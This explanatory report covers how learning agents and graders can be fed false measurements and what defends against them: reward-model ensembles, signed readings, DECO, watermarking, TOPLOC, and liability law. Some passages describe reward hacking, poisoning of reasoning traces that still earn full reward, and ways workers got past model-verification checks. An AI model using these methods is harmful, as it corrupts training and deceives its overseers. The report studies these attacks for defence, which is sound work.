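Training makes shared mistakes more harmful because it pushes the agent towards them. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) compared groups of five reward models that all began from the same pretrained model with groups whose members each began from a different model, pretrained on the same kind of data. When the reward models chose the best of several summaries, the choices of the groups with different starting models beat the original language model's summaries in 90 percent of comparisons, against 87.3 percent for the groups with a shared starting model and 85.3 percent for single reward models.

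Even the varied groups had faults in common. After training against one of them, a chatbot wrote about half its answers as lists, compared with about 8 percent in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length, but a model that learned to write factually accurate ones made them shorter and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training leads the language model to produce text on which all the reward models extrapolate wrongly in the same direction. These were small models by current standards, but *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar pattern with a group of language models as graders. The reward rose more smoothly than with one grader, but late in training it kept rising while accuracy on mathematics problems fell.

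Nobody can detect a shared error from the graders' scores alone. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove this in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. They treat each score as the answer's true quality plus that grader's error. If the quality rose by any amount and every grader's error fell by the same amount, the shared error would change, but the scores and the disagreement between graders would not. Detecting the shared error requires outside information, such as the result of running the code or a known correct answer.

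### Cost and disagreement

The number of sources needed for redundancy rises quickly. Tolerating two false readings takes five sources with a trusted collector, and seven with neither a trusted collector nor signatures. Extra graders often add very little. In Kohli's panel, five judges were worth 1.96 independent votes on average, and the last four added only 0.22. A deployer would probably do better to spend the money for extra graders on a different kind of check, such as having people examine a random sample of answers, though a small sample may not prove much. Afrin and Shihab tried to use outside checks to certify an upper limit on their graders' errors, but they had only 80 pairs of answers and estimate that a useful limit would have needed about 100,000.

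When two sources disagree, an agent can't tell from them alone which to believe, so its response should depend on which mistake would be worse. Marzullo gives the example of a chemical vessel with a pressure-relief valve. The valve should open if any pressure in the combined range is above the safe limit, even if this sometimes opens it unnecessarily. But if a catalyst is safe to inject only above a minimum pressure, the program should wait until every value in the range is above that minimum.

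The equivalent for reward models is to use the lowest score in the group, so that an answer has to score well on all of them. Eisenstein and colleagues found that this generally worked less well than a mean or a median. Using the lowest score also lets a single faulty or hostile grader mark down any answer. Stopping whenever sources disagree has a similar weakness, since anyone who controls one source can halt the system.

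Continuing to use the median avoids that problem but can hide a fault for months. If one of the five thermometers fails and nobody notices, the median stays reliable only if no more than one of the other four gives a false reading. The firm should record how far apart the readings are and have someone inspect any thermometer that keeps differing from the rest. Sometimes that thermometer will be the correct one, for example because the other four all hang on the same cold wall.

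## Proving where a measurement came from

Five thermometers don't help if someone on the network can rewrite all five readings before they reach the controller. A digital signature lets the controller detect such changes. The maker gives each thermometer a private key, which stays inside the device, and a matching public key, which anyone may have. The thermometer uses the private key to compute a signature from its message, and the controller checks the signature with the public key. If anyone changes even one digit of the message, the check fails.

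A signature on "16 degrees" alone would be of little use, because an intruder could record it on a mild day and send it again during a frost. This is called a replay. A safer message includes more than the value:

$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_k(\text{device},\ n,\ t,\ x).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the signature, $k$ the private key, $n$ a counter that rises by one with each reading, $t$ the time on the device's clock and $x$ the temperature. The controller rejects any message whose counter is no higher than the last one it accepted. It can also send the thermometer a random number and require a signed reply that includes it. The operator can send a digest of the reading to an outside timestamping service, which adds the time and signs the result, to get evidence about time that doesn't rely on the device's clock.

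| Element | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Someone with the key approved exactly this message | Whether the value is true, and whether a thief has the key |
| Counter | The message is new, and no earlier one is missing | When the device took the reading |
| Random number from the receiver | The device signed after the request | Whether it also measured after the request |
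| Outside timestamp | The reading existed by that time | How much earlier it existed |

A correctly signed reading can still be false. If someone had warmed a signing thermometer at Charles de Gaulle airport, its 22°C reading would still have carried a valid signature. Signatures also fail if an intruder can get false data signed or if the software that checks them is faulty, as happened in the Ostium and Bonzo Lend losses.

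If the operator averages five signed readings, none of the five signatures is valid for the average. The operator can sign the average itself, but then the deployer has to trust the operator's arithmetic. Alternatively, the operator can pass on all five signed readings and let the deployer repeat the calculation.

### Fetching a value with secure hardware

Most websites don't sign the values they publish. They use HTTPS, which assures a visitor that a page came from the right site but gives the visitor no way to convince anyone else (Hacking Distributed, *town crier*, 2017). This is because the site and the visitor protect their messages with the same secret keys once connected, so the visitor could have forged the page (Zhang, Maram and colleagues, *DECO*, 2019).

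Town Crier, a system for supplying website data to smart contracts, has secure hardware do the fetching. *Katal* (2019) describes the main steps.

1. A contract on the blockchain requests a value, such as a token's price.
2. A relay server passes the request to a program in an enclave, a protected area of an Intel processor that the rest of the computer should be unable to read or alter.
3. The program connects to the website over HTTPS and extracts the value.
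4. The enclave produces an attestation, which is signed evidence of which program is running inside it.
5. The relay sends the value and the attestation to the contract, which checks the attestation and stores the value.

Town Crier also shortens the website's reply, which lowers the fee for putting it on the blockchain. According to Town Crier's own site, users need only believe that SGX, Intel's enclave technology, works properly. *PDFS* (2018) objects that this makes Intel a trusted party.

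Researchers have broken SGX several times. In 2018, the Foreshadow attack extracted the keys that processors use for attestation, and anyone with such a key can make a forged program look genuine. Intel issued fixes, but in 2025 the WireTap attack extracted a key using a device that costs under $1,000 and sits between the processor and its memory. Physical attacks matter here because the relay's operator owns the computer and may have money at stake. Zhang and colleagues point out that using several enclaves would make the data more trustworthy but would not protect private data, since one broken enclave could leak a password.

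### Proving what a website served

DECO lets a prover show a verifier what a website served, without secure hardware or any change to the website. The prover and verifier work together and appear to the website as a single ordinary visitor.

During the opening handshake, the prover and the verifier each receive half of the key that authenticates the session. They use a joint calculation to send the request, so neither sees the other's half. When the reply arrives, the prover commits to it by giving the verifier data that fixes its content without revealing it. The verifier then releases its half of the key. The prover cannot forge a reply before committing, because that takes the whole key, and cannot change the reply afterwards.

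The prover can then reveal one part of the page, or prove a statement about it, such as that a bank balance exceeds $1,000, while keeping the rest secret. A dishonest prover could use this to quote out of context, for example by presenting yesterday's price as today's when the page lists both. DECO therefore also requires the prover to show where on the page the figure appeared.

Zhang and colleagues report 2.85 seconds for the handshake over a long-distance network, 2.52 seconds for the request and 3 to 13 seconds to generate the proofs in their applications, a total of roughly 8 to 18 seconds. That is too slow for an exchange that must update its prices every second or two, but the delay would hardly matter for settling a bet on yesterday's temperature.

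DECO's security proof assumes that the website answers honestly. If an exchange displays $3.00 because one buyer overpaid, DECO produces a valid proof that the exchange displayed $3.00. The prover and the verifier could also collude, since together they hold the whole key. A smart contract can't take part in the handshake, so it has to rely on outside computers as verifiers. Zhang and colleagues suggest asking several and requiring a majority to agree.

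### Cameras that sign their pictures

A camera can sign each picture as it takes it. Several manufacturers now sell cameras that do this under the C2PA standard, which also lets editing software add signed records of later changes. If a robot is scored by video, a signing camera would stop anyone from replacing frames on the way to the reward model. The camera would have to number the frames too, or someone could drop the ones that showed a failure.

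A camera's signature is still valid when a gripper is held between the camera and the object, or when the camera photographs a printed picture. The deployer also has to trust the manufacturer to protect the signing keys and write sound software. In 2010 and 2011, the software company ElcomSoft extracted signing keys from Canon and Nikon cameras and produced forged pictures that passed the manufacturers' own checks. In September 2025, Nikon suspended its new C2PA service after a photographer used a camera's multiple-exposure mode to get it to sign a picture it had not taken. Nikon then revoked the certificates it had issued.

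### A secret signal in the agent's actions

Stuxnet, a worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings before each attack and replayed them in a loop during the attack. Dynamic watermarking can detect such false readings even if the sensor itself produces them. The controller adds a small, secret, random signal to its actions and checks that the sensor's readings respond to it.

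Satchidanandan and Kumar (2016), in *Dynamic Watermarking*, start with a system that has one sensor and one controller. Let $x_t$ be the true state at time $t$, such as a water tank's temperature relative to its target, and $z_t$ the sensor's report. If the controller's ordinary rule $g$ uses only the latest report, the system follows

$$x_{t+1} = a x_t + b u_t + w_{t+1}, \qquad u_t = g(z_t) + e_t.$$

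The action $u_t$ is the heating, $e_t$ is the secret signal and $w_t$ is natural random disturbance. The known numbers $a$ and $b$ describe how much of the present temperature carries over and how strongly the heating acts. The controller runs two tests over many readings, with $\sigma_w^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$ for the variances of the disturbance and the secret signal:

$$\text{average of } \big(z_{t+1} - a z_t - b\,g(z_t) - b e_t\big)^2 = \sigma_w^2,$$

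$$\text{average of } \big(z_{t+1} - a z_t - b\,g(z_t)\big)^2 = b^2\sigma_e^2 + \sigma_w^2.$$

The first test removes every known influence, including the secret signal, and should leave only natural disturbance. The second removes every known influence except the secret signal. Suppose $b = 1$ and both the signal and the disturbance have a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees, so each has a variance of 0.01.

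| What the sensor reports | First test (should be 0.01) | Second test (should be 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| The true temperature | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| A looped recording of earlier readings | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Invented readings with realistic disturbance | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Exactly what the controller's model predicts | 0.01 | 0 |

The looped recording contains an old secret signal, which doesn't match the current one. The controller needs both tests because a sensor that reports the model's own predictions passes the first, as the last row shows. Satchidanandan and Kumar prove that if a sensor passes both tests in the long run, and the system settles down when left alone, the average squared error in the sensor's reports must be zero. Without the secret signal, a sensor with access to the controller's rule could simulate the whole system and report false measurements that the controller could never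 detect.

The secret signal makes the temperature less steady. In this example it doubles the variance around the target. A signal half as strong would raise the variance by only a quarter but would take longer to reveal false readings. The proof applies to an infinite series of readings, so practical versions use a limited number. *Sensor Switching Control Under Attacks Detectable by Finite Sample Dynamic Watermarking Tests* (2019) describes tests that aim to detect attacks above a chosen size. According to *A Survey of Cybersecurity of Digital Manufacturing* (2020), engineers have tried watermarking on a laboratory transport system and on a real self-driving vehicle. Watermarking only detects an attack, so the deployer still has to decide what the controller should do next.

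Watermarking works only when the agent can affect what the sensor measures. A heating controller could use it to check an indoor thermometer but not one at the airport, because its heating doesn't change the temperature there. The method also needs an accurate model of the system. If a thermometer already read two degrees low when engineers fitted the model, the error may be built into the model, and the thermometer would then pass the check. The watermark signal must also stay secret from anyone who might tamper with the readings. If a learning agent might falsify its own readings, a separate component should add the signal.

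### Training on other people's computers

A language-model developer that borrows computers from strangers has a similar problem, because it can't see what those computers do. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes training a model with 32 billion parameters this way, with computers that anyone could contribute. The contributed computers generated answers to mathematics and programming problems, and the developer's own machines used those answers to update the model. A contributor could save money by generating answers with a smaller model, which would corrupt the record of what the model being trained does.

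To catch this, the project used TOPLOC, a method that Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (*TOPLOC*, 2025) had designed for checking companies that run models for others. As a model writes, it computes a long list of internal numbers for each token. Every 32 tokens, the worker takes the 128 largest numbers from the last list and encodes them in a 258-byte proof. Storing the full lists for those tokens would take 262 kilobytes. A trusted validator then runs the finished text through the correct model and compares its numbers with the proof. Checking the text this way is up to 100 times faster than writing it, because the validator can process all the tokens at once.

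The comparison has to allow for small differences because different graphics processors round numbers differently. TOPLOC mainly compares each number's exponent, which gives its rough size, and accepts up to 38 mismatches out of 128. In tests with different hardware and software, honest runs produced at most 28 mismatches. Secretly changing the prompt produced at least 67, even when the change was a short instruction to praise tacos, and using a different model produced at least 125. TOPLOC made no errors in these tests, but Ong and colleagues expect slight changes to a model or prompt to be much harder to detect.

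They also found that a worker can get around it by writing the text with a cheap model and then running it through the correct model to produce a valid proof. INTELLECT-2 therefore checked how likely the correct model was to choose each token, because text from another model contains too many unlikely choices. A formula assigned the problems, and validators could repeat it, so workers could not pick easy ones. A worker that failed a check lost its place and paid a penalty. Making the proofs slowed the workers by about 1 percent. Validators checked only random samples and usually finished within a minute.

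Workers on a later project tried this trick in practice. Templar Research's *grail-v0* describes a network that pays people to generate training answers and checks a fingerprint of the model's internal numbers, much as TOPLOC does. Early on, some workers generated answers with a smaller model and used the correct one only for the proof. Others changed the first few words of an answer to give away the solution, so the rest needed hardly any reasoning. The fingerprints were valid in both cases. Templar Research added a check on the least likely tenth of the tokens, which also examines the start of each answer separately. This check sometimes flags honest workers, so the network bans a worker only when a large share of its sampled answers fail. The network also trains on answers before the validators have finished checking them, so a cheater can influence one round of about six minutes.

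Other checks rest on different assumptions. Xia, Tong and colleagues (2025) propose a system whose checks add about 1 percent overhead to running the model and which is secure if at least one verifier is honest. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) breaks Soter, a scheme in which secure hardware hides test inputs among real ones. The tests were all combinations of a fixed set of secret values, so an attacker who observed enough of them could recognise new ones and get past the check. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026) examines methods that identify a model from its answers. It proves that a substitute model can't imitate the original on every question but can fool a user who asks only a few simple ones.

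### Poisoned answers with correct rewards

Even if a validator confirms the reward, an answer can teach the wrong thing. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, studied training in which several computers share their answers and each one updates its own model. The grader checks only the format and the final result, so an attacker can hide something in the reasoning and still earn full marks. The training method then reinforces every word of the answer by the same amount,

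$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $r_i$ is the answer's reward, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation for all the answers to the same problem. If an attacker supplies all 12 answers to a problem, it can make six correct but poisoned and six gibberish. The mean and the standard deviation are then both 0.5, and every word of the poisoned answers gets a strong positive weight of 1.

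When attackers supplied a quarter of the answers, honest models were inserting an irrelevant phrase into almost all their answers after about 40 updates. In another test, about 90 percent of the relevant answers came to include the claim that 2 + 2 = 5. A check on token probabilities stopped the irrelevant phrase but not the false sum, probably because a small model is fairly likely to write "5" there. In a separate test, a second model acting as judge caught more than 96 percent of both kinds of poisoned answer but also rejected a quarter of good honest ones. Neither defence stopped an attack that taught the models to write correct but needlessly long answers. Blagoev and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to the defences.

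### Authenticating the reward itself

INTELLECT-2's workers both wrote the answers and ran the graders. The listed checks cover the text thoroughly, but they test only whether a reported reward falls within set bounds. Correct answers earned 1 and wrong answers 0, so a worker that reported 1 for a wrong answer would have passed that check. Templar Research's validators address this by recomputing the reward. Recomputing is easy for a sum with a stored answer, but impossible for a person's rating or a camera's view of a drawer.

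To prove where a score came from, the grader would have to sign it. The signed record should include a digest of the exact answer, the task, the grader's version and a counter, since otherwise an intruder could attach a good score to a different answer. Proposals of this kind seem to be rare. *Artificial Id* (Shkolnikov, 2026) recommends authenticating the observations and consequences from which a continuously adapting agent learns, so that outsiders can't reshape the agent by falsifying them. The paper gives no detailed design and lists the threat as "Not tested".

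Two other 2026 projects address related problems. BlockEden.xyz's *Gensyn Judge* (2026) describes a commercial service, launched in April, for verifiable evaluation of models. It says earlier systems proved only that a computation had taken place, not that the model was any good. *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant* (2026) describes a method that rewards a learner for reducing its error on test data it never trains on. "Signed" here means the reward can be negative. Keeping the test data sealed makes the score harder to game but doesn't prove who produced the score.

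In 2019, a bug in OpenAI's code negated GPT-2's rewards. Digital signatures on the raters' scores would not have helped, because the scores were genuine and the error occurred after the raters could have signed them. The table shows which links of the measurement chain each method protects.

| Method | Links it protects | Links it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signed sensor reading | Recording and delivery after the device signs | Sensing, interpretation, and combination unless the receiver can repeat it |
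| Town Crier and DECO | Delivery from the website to the user | Everything before the website published the value |
| Signing camera | Recording and delivery of the picture | What stands in front of the lens, and how a reward model interprets it |
| Dynamic watermarking | Sensing to delivery, for a quantity the agent can change | Later steps, such as combining the reading into a score |
| TOPLOC | The origin of the answer that the grader scores | The grader's verdict and the reported reward |
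| Recomputing the reward | Interpretation and recording of the score | Mistakes in the grader, which the validator repeats |

Facebook's inflated viewing times would have passed any check on delivery, because advertisers received exactly the figures that Facebook had calculated.

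## Who answers when an agent acts on a false reading

Facebook's advertisers knew whom to sue over the inflated viewing times, but many false readings pass through several parties who have never heard of one another. Suppose a gambler tries to win a bet by warming the airport thermometer from the first section, during a week when the heating controller is testing a new, economical schedule. The warm reading gives the schedule a bad score, so the controller drops it, and the household pays €200 more for heating that winter.

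Six parties were involved. The gambler manipulated the reading. The weather service owns the instrument, and a data company publishes what it records. A software company developed the controller, the heating firm deployed it, and the household uses it.

The gambler caused the harm, and the heating firm also caused it, in a weaker sense, by choosing to depend on a single thermometer. The weather service could have prevented it with a better fence, and the heating firm could have prevented it by comparing the reading with a second station, at almost no cost. Legally, the household's best claim is probably against the heating firm, because they have a contract, although the firm did nothing dishonest. The gambler may have committed a crime against the weather service and still owe the household nothing, because courts are reluctant to make people pay for a stranger's purely financial losses.

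### The cheapest precaution

Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar, argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the party that could have avoided an accident most cheaply should bear its cost. The aim is to minimize the combined cost of accidents and precautions.

Suppose a fleet of delivery robots crosses the road whenever a data feed reports that the traffic lights have stopped the cars. False reports lead to two injuries a year, which cost an average of €50,000 each. The feed's operator could fit a second sensor to every light, or the robots' developer could add a camera to each robot to check the light before it crosses.

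| Precaution | Cost per year | Harm prevented per year | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's second sensor | €60,000 | €90,000 | €30,000 |
| Developer's camera check | €20,000 | €80,000 | €60,000 |
| Both | €80,000 | €98,000 | €18,000 |

If the developer has to pay for the injuries, it will add the camera check, and the check and the remaining injuries will together cost €40,000 a year. If the operator has to pay, it will fit the sensors, and the total will be €70,000 a year. The operator could instead pay the developer to add the camera check, but only if the two companies know about each other and can agree on terms.

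Negligence law sometimes uses similar arithmetic. In a 1947 case about a drifting barge, the American judge Learned Hand reasoned that a party is careless if it omits a precaution when

$$B < PL,$$

where $B$ is the cost of the precaution, $P$ the probability of the accident and $L$ the loss. Each precaution in the table passes this test if the other is missing. Once the robots have cameras, though, the second sensor prevents only another €18,000 of harm for €60,000, so leaving it out is no longer careless. An operator that doesn't know what its customers check can't work out how careful it ought to be.

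A court usually doesn't know how the cost of an accident compares with the cost of preventing it. Guido Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff suggested in 1972 that it need only ask who was best placed to compare those costs and act on the result. For a false reading, that is often the developer or deployer, who knows how the agent will use the number and can limit that use. But it may be the operator of the measuring system if the fault lies inside equipment or software nobody else can inspect.

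The rule also fails if the party it holds liable can't pay. A developer with only €15,000 to lose has no financial reason to spend €20,000 on cameras. Compulsory insurance would help, provided the insurer checks what the developer has installed.

Some critics reject the aim itself. The legal philosopher Ernest Weinrib holds that private law exists to correct a wrong one person has done to another. On that view, a deployer isn't a wrongdoer just because it could have caught the manipulation at little expense, and the manipulator is no less of one. The two positions are easier to combine in practice than in theory. A court can let the victim recover from the deployer and let the deployer pursue the manipulator, though the deployer may never find the manipulator or get the money back.

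A useful public service might also stop publishing its readings if it were liable for every private use of them. In 1980, fishermen died in a storm off New England that the official forecast had missed. A trial judge held the US government liable because the weather service had not properly repaired a buoy with a faulty wind sensor. An appeal court reversed the decision in 1986 because US law protects the government's policy choices from such claims, and the court counted the buoy's upkeep as a policy choice.

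### Lion Air 610

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the sea shortly after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Its flight software had acted on readings from one miscalibrated sensor. The fullest account is the *2018 035 PK LQP Final Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee.

The sensor measures the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle gets too large, the wing loses lift. A new feature called MCAS pushed the nose down when the measured angle was high, but only in manual flight with the flaps retracted. The aircraft had two of these sensors, and MCAS used one on each flight. On the first flight of the day it used the left one, which read about 21 degrees higher than the right.

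MCAS could move the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, by up to 2.5 degrees at a time. When the pilots moved it back with an electric switch, MCAS reset and could move it again five seconds later. The captain countered it repeatedly, then handed over to the first officer, whose corrections were too small, so the stabiliser moved further out of position. By the end, the pilots were pulling on the control column with 103 pounds of force, although regulations allow a design to require no more than 75.

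KNKT listed nine contributing factors in chronological order and did not rank them. It counted something as a contributing factor if the accident would have been less likely or less severe without it.

Several of the factors concern Boeing. Its safety assessment assumed that pilots would respond to an unwanted activation correctly and within about three seconds. The crew of the previous flight, which had the same fault, needed 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand the problem. Because of its assumption, Boeing classed the failure in normal flight as "major", which allows a probability of up to 1 in 100,000, rather than "hazardous", which allows 1 in 10 million. KNKT estimated that these sensors had failed about once per million hours on the 737 MAX. A single sensor was therefore reliable enough for the "major" classification but failed about ten times too often for the "hazardous" one. The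 estimate is very rough because it rests on one failure, and the same sensor had a better record on other aircraft.

Boeing also left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals and training. A software error had disabled a cockpit warning meant to show when the two sensors disagreed, and neither Boeing nor the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) noticed the error before the aircraft entered service.

An engineer had fitted the faulty sensor as a replacement in Denpasar, Bali, the day before the crash. Xtra Aerospace, a repair shop in Florida, had repaired the sensor earlier, and KNKT concluded that the shop had most likely miscalibrated it. The shop's test equipment had a switch that could introduce such an error if left in the wrong position, and Xtra had no written instructions for using the equipment. The FAA revoked Xtra's repair certificate on the day the investigators published their findings,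 according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019).

Lion Air and its maintenance firm, Batam Aero Technic, missed several chances to catch the error. In Boeing's later tests, a sensor with this much error failed the installation check. The engineer in Denpasar had not recorded the values from that check, so KNKT could not determine whether it had been done properly. The crew of the next flight stopped MCAS by switching off the electric trim and landed safely. But their log entry didn't mention switching off the trim or the stall warning that had shaken the captain's control column throughout the flight, so the mechanics and the crew of flight 610 lacked the most useful facts. The first officer on flight 610 had shown difficulty with checklists and aircraft handling during earlier training.

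Among the regulators, KNKT mainly criticised the FAA, which had delegated part of the certification to Boeing and did not supervise it enough. During development, Boeing had raised the limit on each MCAS movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees without submitting the required documentation, so the FAA's flight-control specialists may not have known about the change. An FAA office had also approved Xtra's test equipment without noticing the missing instructions.

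Which of these parties could have prevented the crash most cheaply depends on whether one counts only that crash or the later one too. A page of instructions in Florida might have prevented this miscalibration for almost nothing, but it would not have prevented the March 2019 crash of an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX, which involved a different faulty sensor. Boeing could have guarded against both by having the software compare two sensors already on the aircraft. It has since made this change, and MCAS now stays off if the sensors differ by 5.5 degrees or more. Pilots can fly without MCAS, so the software doesn't have to identify the faulty sensor.

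KNKT's list is not a finding of liability. In January 2021, Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a US criminal charge that two of its pilots had misled the FAA about MCAS. The charge did not concern the decision to use one sensor. About $1.8 billion went to airlines and $500 million to the families of people killed in the two crashes. A jury later acquitted the only Boeing pilot charged. Boeing has settled most of the families' civil claims.

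MCAS did not learn, so investigators could say exactly how it would respond to a given reading on any flight. After an accident with a learning agent, they would also have to find out which past readings had shaped its behaviour, and the developer might not have kept those readings.

### Injury from a defective product

Someone hurt by one of the delivery robots might struggle to prove which company had been careless. Under the European Union's product liability law, *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces rules from 1985, an injured person has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anybody was negligent. According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. The directive covers products placed on the market after that date.

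The directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on a device or as an online service, and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. Under the directive's recitals, information is not a product, so the rules don't apply to the contents of an e-book or a media file. IAPP's *EU product liability directive 101 chart* (2024) notes that free and open-source software is also exempt if its supplier offers it non-commercially. A manufacturer that builds such software into a commercial product is still liable for defects in that software. This matters for robots because several of the reward models described earlier are free to download.

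A live data feed falls between software and information. The directive covers this through the concept of a related service, a digital service without which a product could not perform one of its functions. The recitals give the example of continuous traffic data for a navigation system. A related service counts as a component of the product if the manufacturer controls it, which includes authorising or consenting to its supply by another company.

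Suppose the feed wrongly reports that the cars have stopped, and a robot rolls out in front of a cyclist, who breaks an arm. If the robot's manufacturer built the feed into its design, the feed is a component. The cyclist can claim from the manufacturer even though another company sent the false report, and can probably also claim from that company as the maker of a defective component. If both are liable, each owes the full amount, and they can argue about how to share it. The manufacturer can't reduce what it owes by showing that a hacker exploited a weakness in the robot.

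The position changes if the delivery company replaced the original feed with a cheaper one without the manufacturer's consent, because the new feed is outside the manufacturer's control. The cyclist could still argue that a robot that relies on any single feed is defective by design. If the change counts as a substantial modification, the delivery company takes on the liability of a manufacturer.

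Liability is less clear if the robot reads a public web page, such as a weather report, to decide whether the road is icy. The publisher could say that it only supplied information and never agreed to have its page used to control a robot. No court has yet had to decide this question. American courts faced a similar one in the 1980s, when they treated mass-produced aeronautical charts as products and held the publisher strictly liable for errors. In 1991, a federal appeals court refused to do the same for a mushroom guide whose readers had fallen seriously ill, and compared charts to a compass. A feed that a machine follows automatically seems closer to a chart or compass than to a mushroom guide.

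Liability is also difficult to settle when the false reading occurred during training. Suppose a faulty grader rewarded the robot for crossing too early, and the developer stopped using the grader before selling any robots. The robot can work without the grader, so the grader is hardly a related service. The cyclist would have to claim against the robot's manufacturer for defective software. The manufacturer might have a contract claim against the grader's supplier, if it could show which scores had taught the robot to cross too early. The directive also lists a product's ability to keep learning after its sale among the things a court considers when deciding whether the product is defective.

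The cyclist can't see the feed's records, but a court can order the companies to disclose evidence. The court may presume that the robot was defective if they refuse, or if a defect is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial losses or damage to property used only for business. Few of the losses described in the sections on advertising, benchmarks and price feeds would qualify. In 2026 Bonzo reimbursed its users for losses caused by a fault in its supplier's software, but the directive would not have required it to.

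### Rules for suppliers of AI systems

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems before any accident happens. Its detailed rules apply mainly to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess people's credit, or keep certain regulated products safe. They would not normally cover a home heating controller, a video recommender or an ad bidder.

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system has to make it as resilient as possible to errors and faults, both in the system and in its surroundings. The Act mentions redundancy and backup plans as ways to do this. If a system keeps learning in use, its provider has to reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs. The provider also has to guard, where appropriate, against attacks such as the poisoning of training data. Deployers have a narrower duty to make sure that any input data they control is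 relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose.

The Act also requires a company that sells tools, components or services for a high-risk system to make a written agreement with the system's provider, covering the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply. A commercial grader built into such a system would probably fall under this rule. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless they supply a general-purpose AI model. The Act does not specify the agreement's terms in detail, so a small robot company may get little information or help from a large supplier.

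These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for stand-alone high-risk systems, and a year later for AI in regulated products such as lifts. The Digital Omnibus amendments move those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

Regulators enforce the EU AI Act with fines, and it gives injured people no general right to compensation. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make compensation claims over harm caused by AI easier to prove, but abandoned it in 2025.

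### Mango Markets and the meaning of "borrow"

When the loss is purely financial, the victims may have to rely on fraud law, which works poorly if only a program was deceived. In October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg traded with himself to push up the price of MNGO, the token of Mango Markets, a blockchain trading and lending service. He then used his position, at its inflated value, as collateral to take out about $110 million that belonged to other users. He later returned about $67 million under a deal with Mango's community.

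Eisenberg openly called what he had done a "successful and legal trading strategy", but in April 2024 a New York jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. Bloomberg's *Crypto Trader's Fraud Conviction Undercuts Exchange Code Defense* (2024) quotes a lawyer, Jonathan Schmalfeld, who said "He didn't even lie to the machine" and doubted that wire fraud fitted the facts.

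The trial judge, Arun Subramanian, overturned all three convictions in May 2025, on two grounds. He set aside the commodities convictions because Eisenberg had traded from Puerto Rico and the case had too little connection with New York, where prosecutors had brought it. That ruling did not decide whether the trades were legal.

The judge acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because the evidence did not show that he had made a false statement, according to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*. Mango had no terms of service, and nothing at the trial showed that pressing the "borrow" button included a promise to repay. Prosecutors had also argued that Eisenberg gave the impression that his collateral was valuable. The judge answered that the platform measured the collateral's value itself, so Eisenberg had not misrepresented it.

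By the test in the first section, this last point has some merit, because the feed reported prices at which MNGO had actually traded, and Mango had chosen to lend against those prices. But the argument covers only what happened on Mango. According to WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025), the court did not accept that Mango's code could make it lawful to manipulate MNGO's price on other trading platforms, and judged that conduct by its effect on the wider market.

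Prosecutors appealed and filed their arguments on 22 December 2025. They say that "borrow" in its ordinary sense implies repayment, and that Mango's user guide told borrowers to pay interest and keep enough collateral until they repaid the loan. They also compare Mango's code to the programs banks use to approve loans, and point out that people could pause or change the code, as they did after Eisenberg's trades. No ruling on the appeal had been reported by early December 2026.

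The comparison with a bank's software seems partly right, since a false loan application is still dishonest when a computer reads it. But a loan application contains a statement by the applicant, whereas Eisenberg made trades and clicked a button, and what the click meant depended on which documents Mango's developers had written. In the LIBOR trials, a jury could at least ask whether a submitter believed the figure they submitted.

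DL News' *Court dispatch* reports that lawyers for James and Anton Peraire-Bueno, two brothers charged over a $25 million scheme that exploited crypto trading bots, cited the acquittal when they asked a judge to dismiss the case. The brothers' first trial had ended without a verdict.

Mango's developers could have prevented the loss by limiting how much anyone could borrow against a thinly traded token, as lenders on other platforms do. That would have been easier than having a court now decide who is responsible. Clear terms of use would have made the fraud charge easier to prove, though they would not have stopped the trades.

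### What a disclaimer can do

Feed operators usually try to settle liability in advance. The US National Weather Service provides its data "as is", puts the whole risk of use on the user, and denies liability to users and third parties. Chainlink, a large supplier of price feeds for automated contracts, tells developers in its documentation that they are responsible for assessing the accuracy, availability and quality of the data they choose. Commercial data contracts often limit the supplier's liability to the fees paid over a recent period, such as a year.

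A contract generally binds only those who agreed to it. The cyclist never accepted the traffic feed's terms, so those terms can't take away a claim for a broken arm. The EU directive expressly bars companies from using a contract to limit their liability to the injured person. In the UK, a business cannot use a contract term or a notice to exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence.

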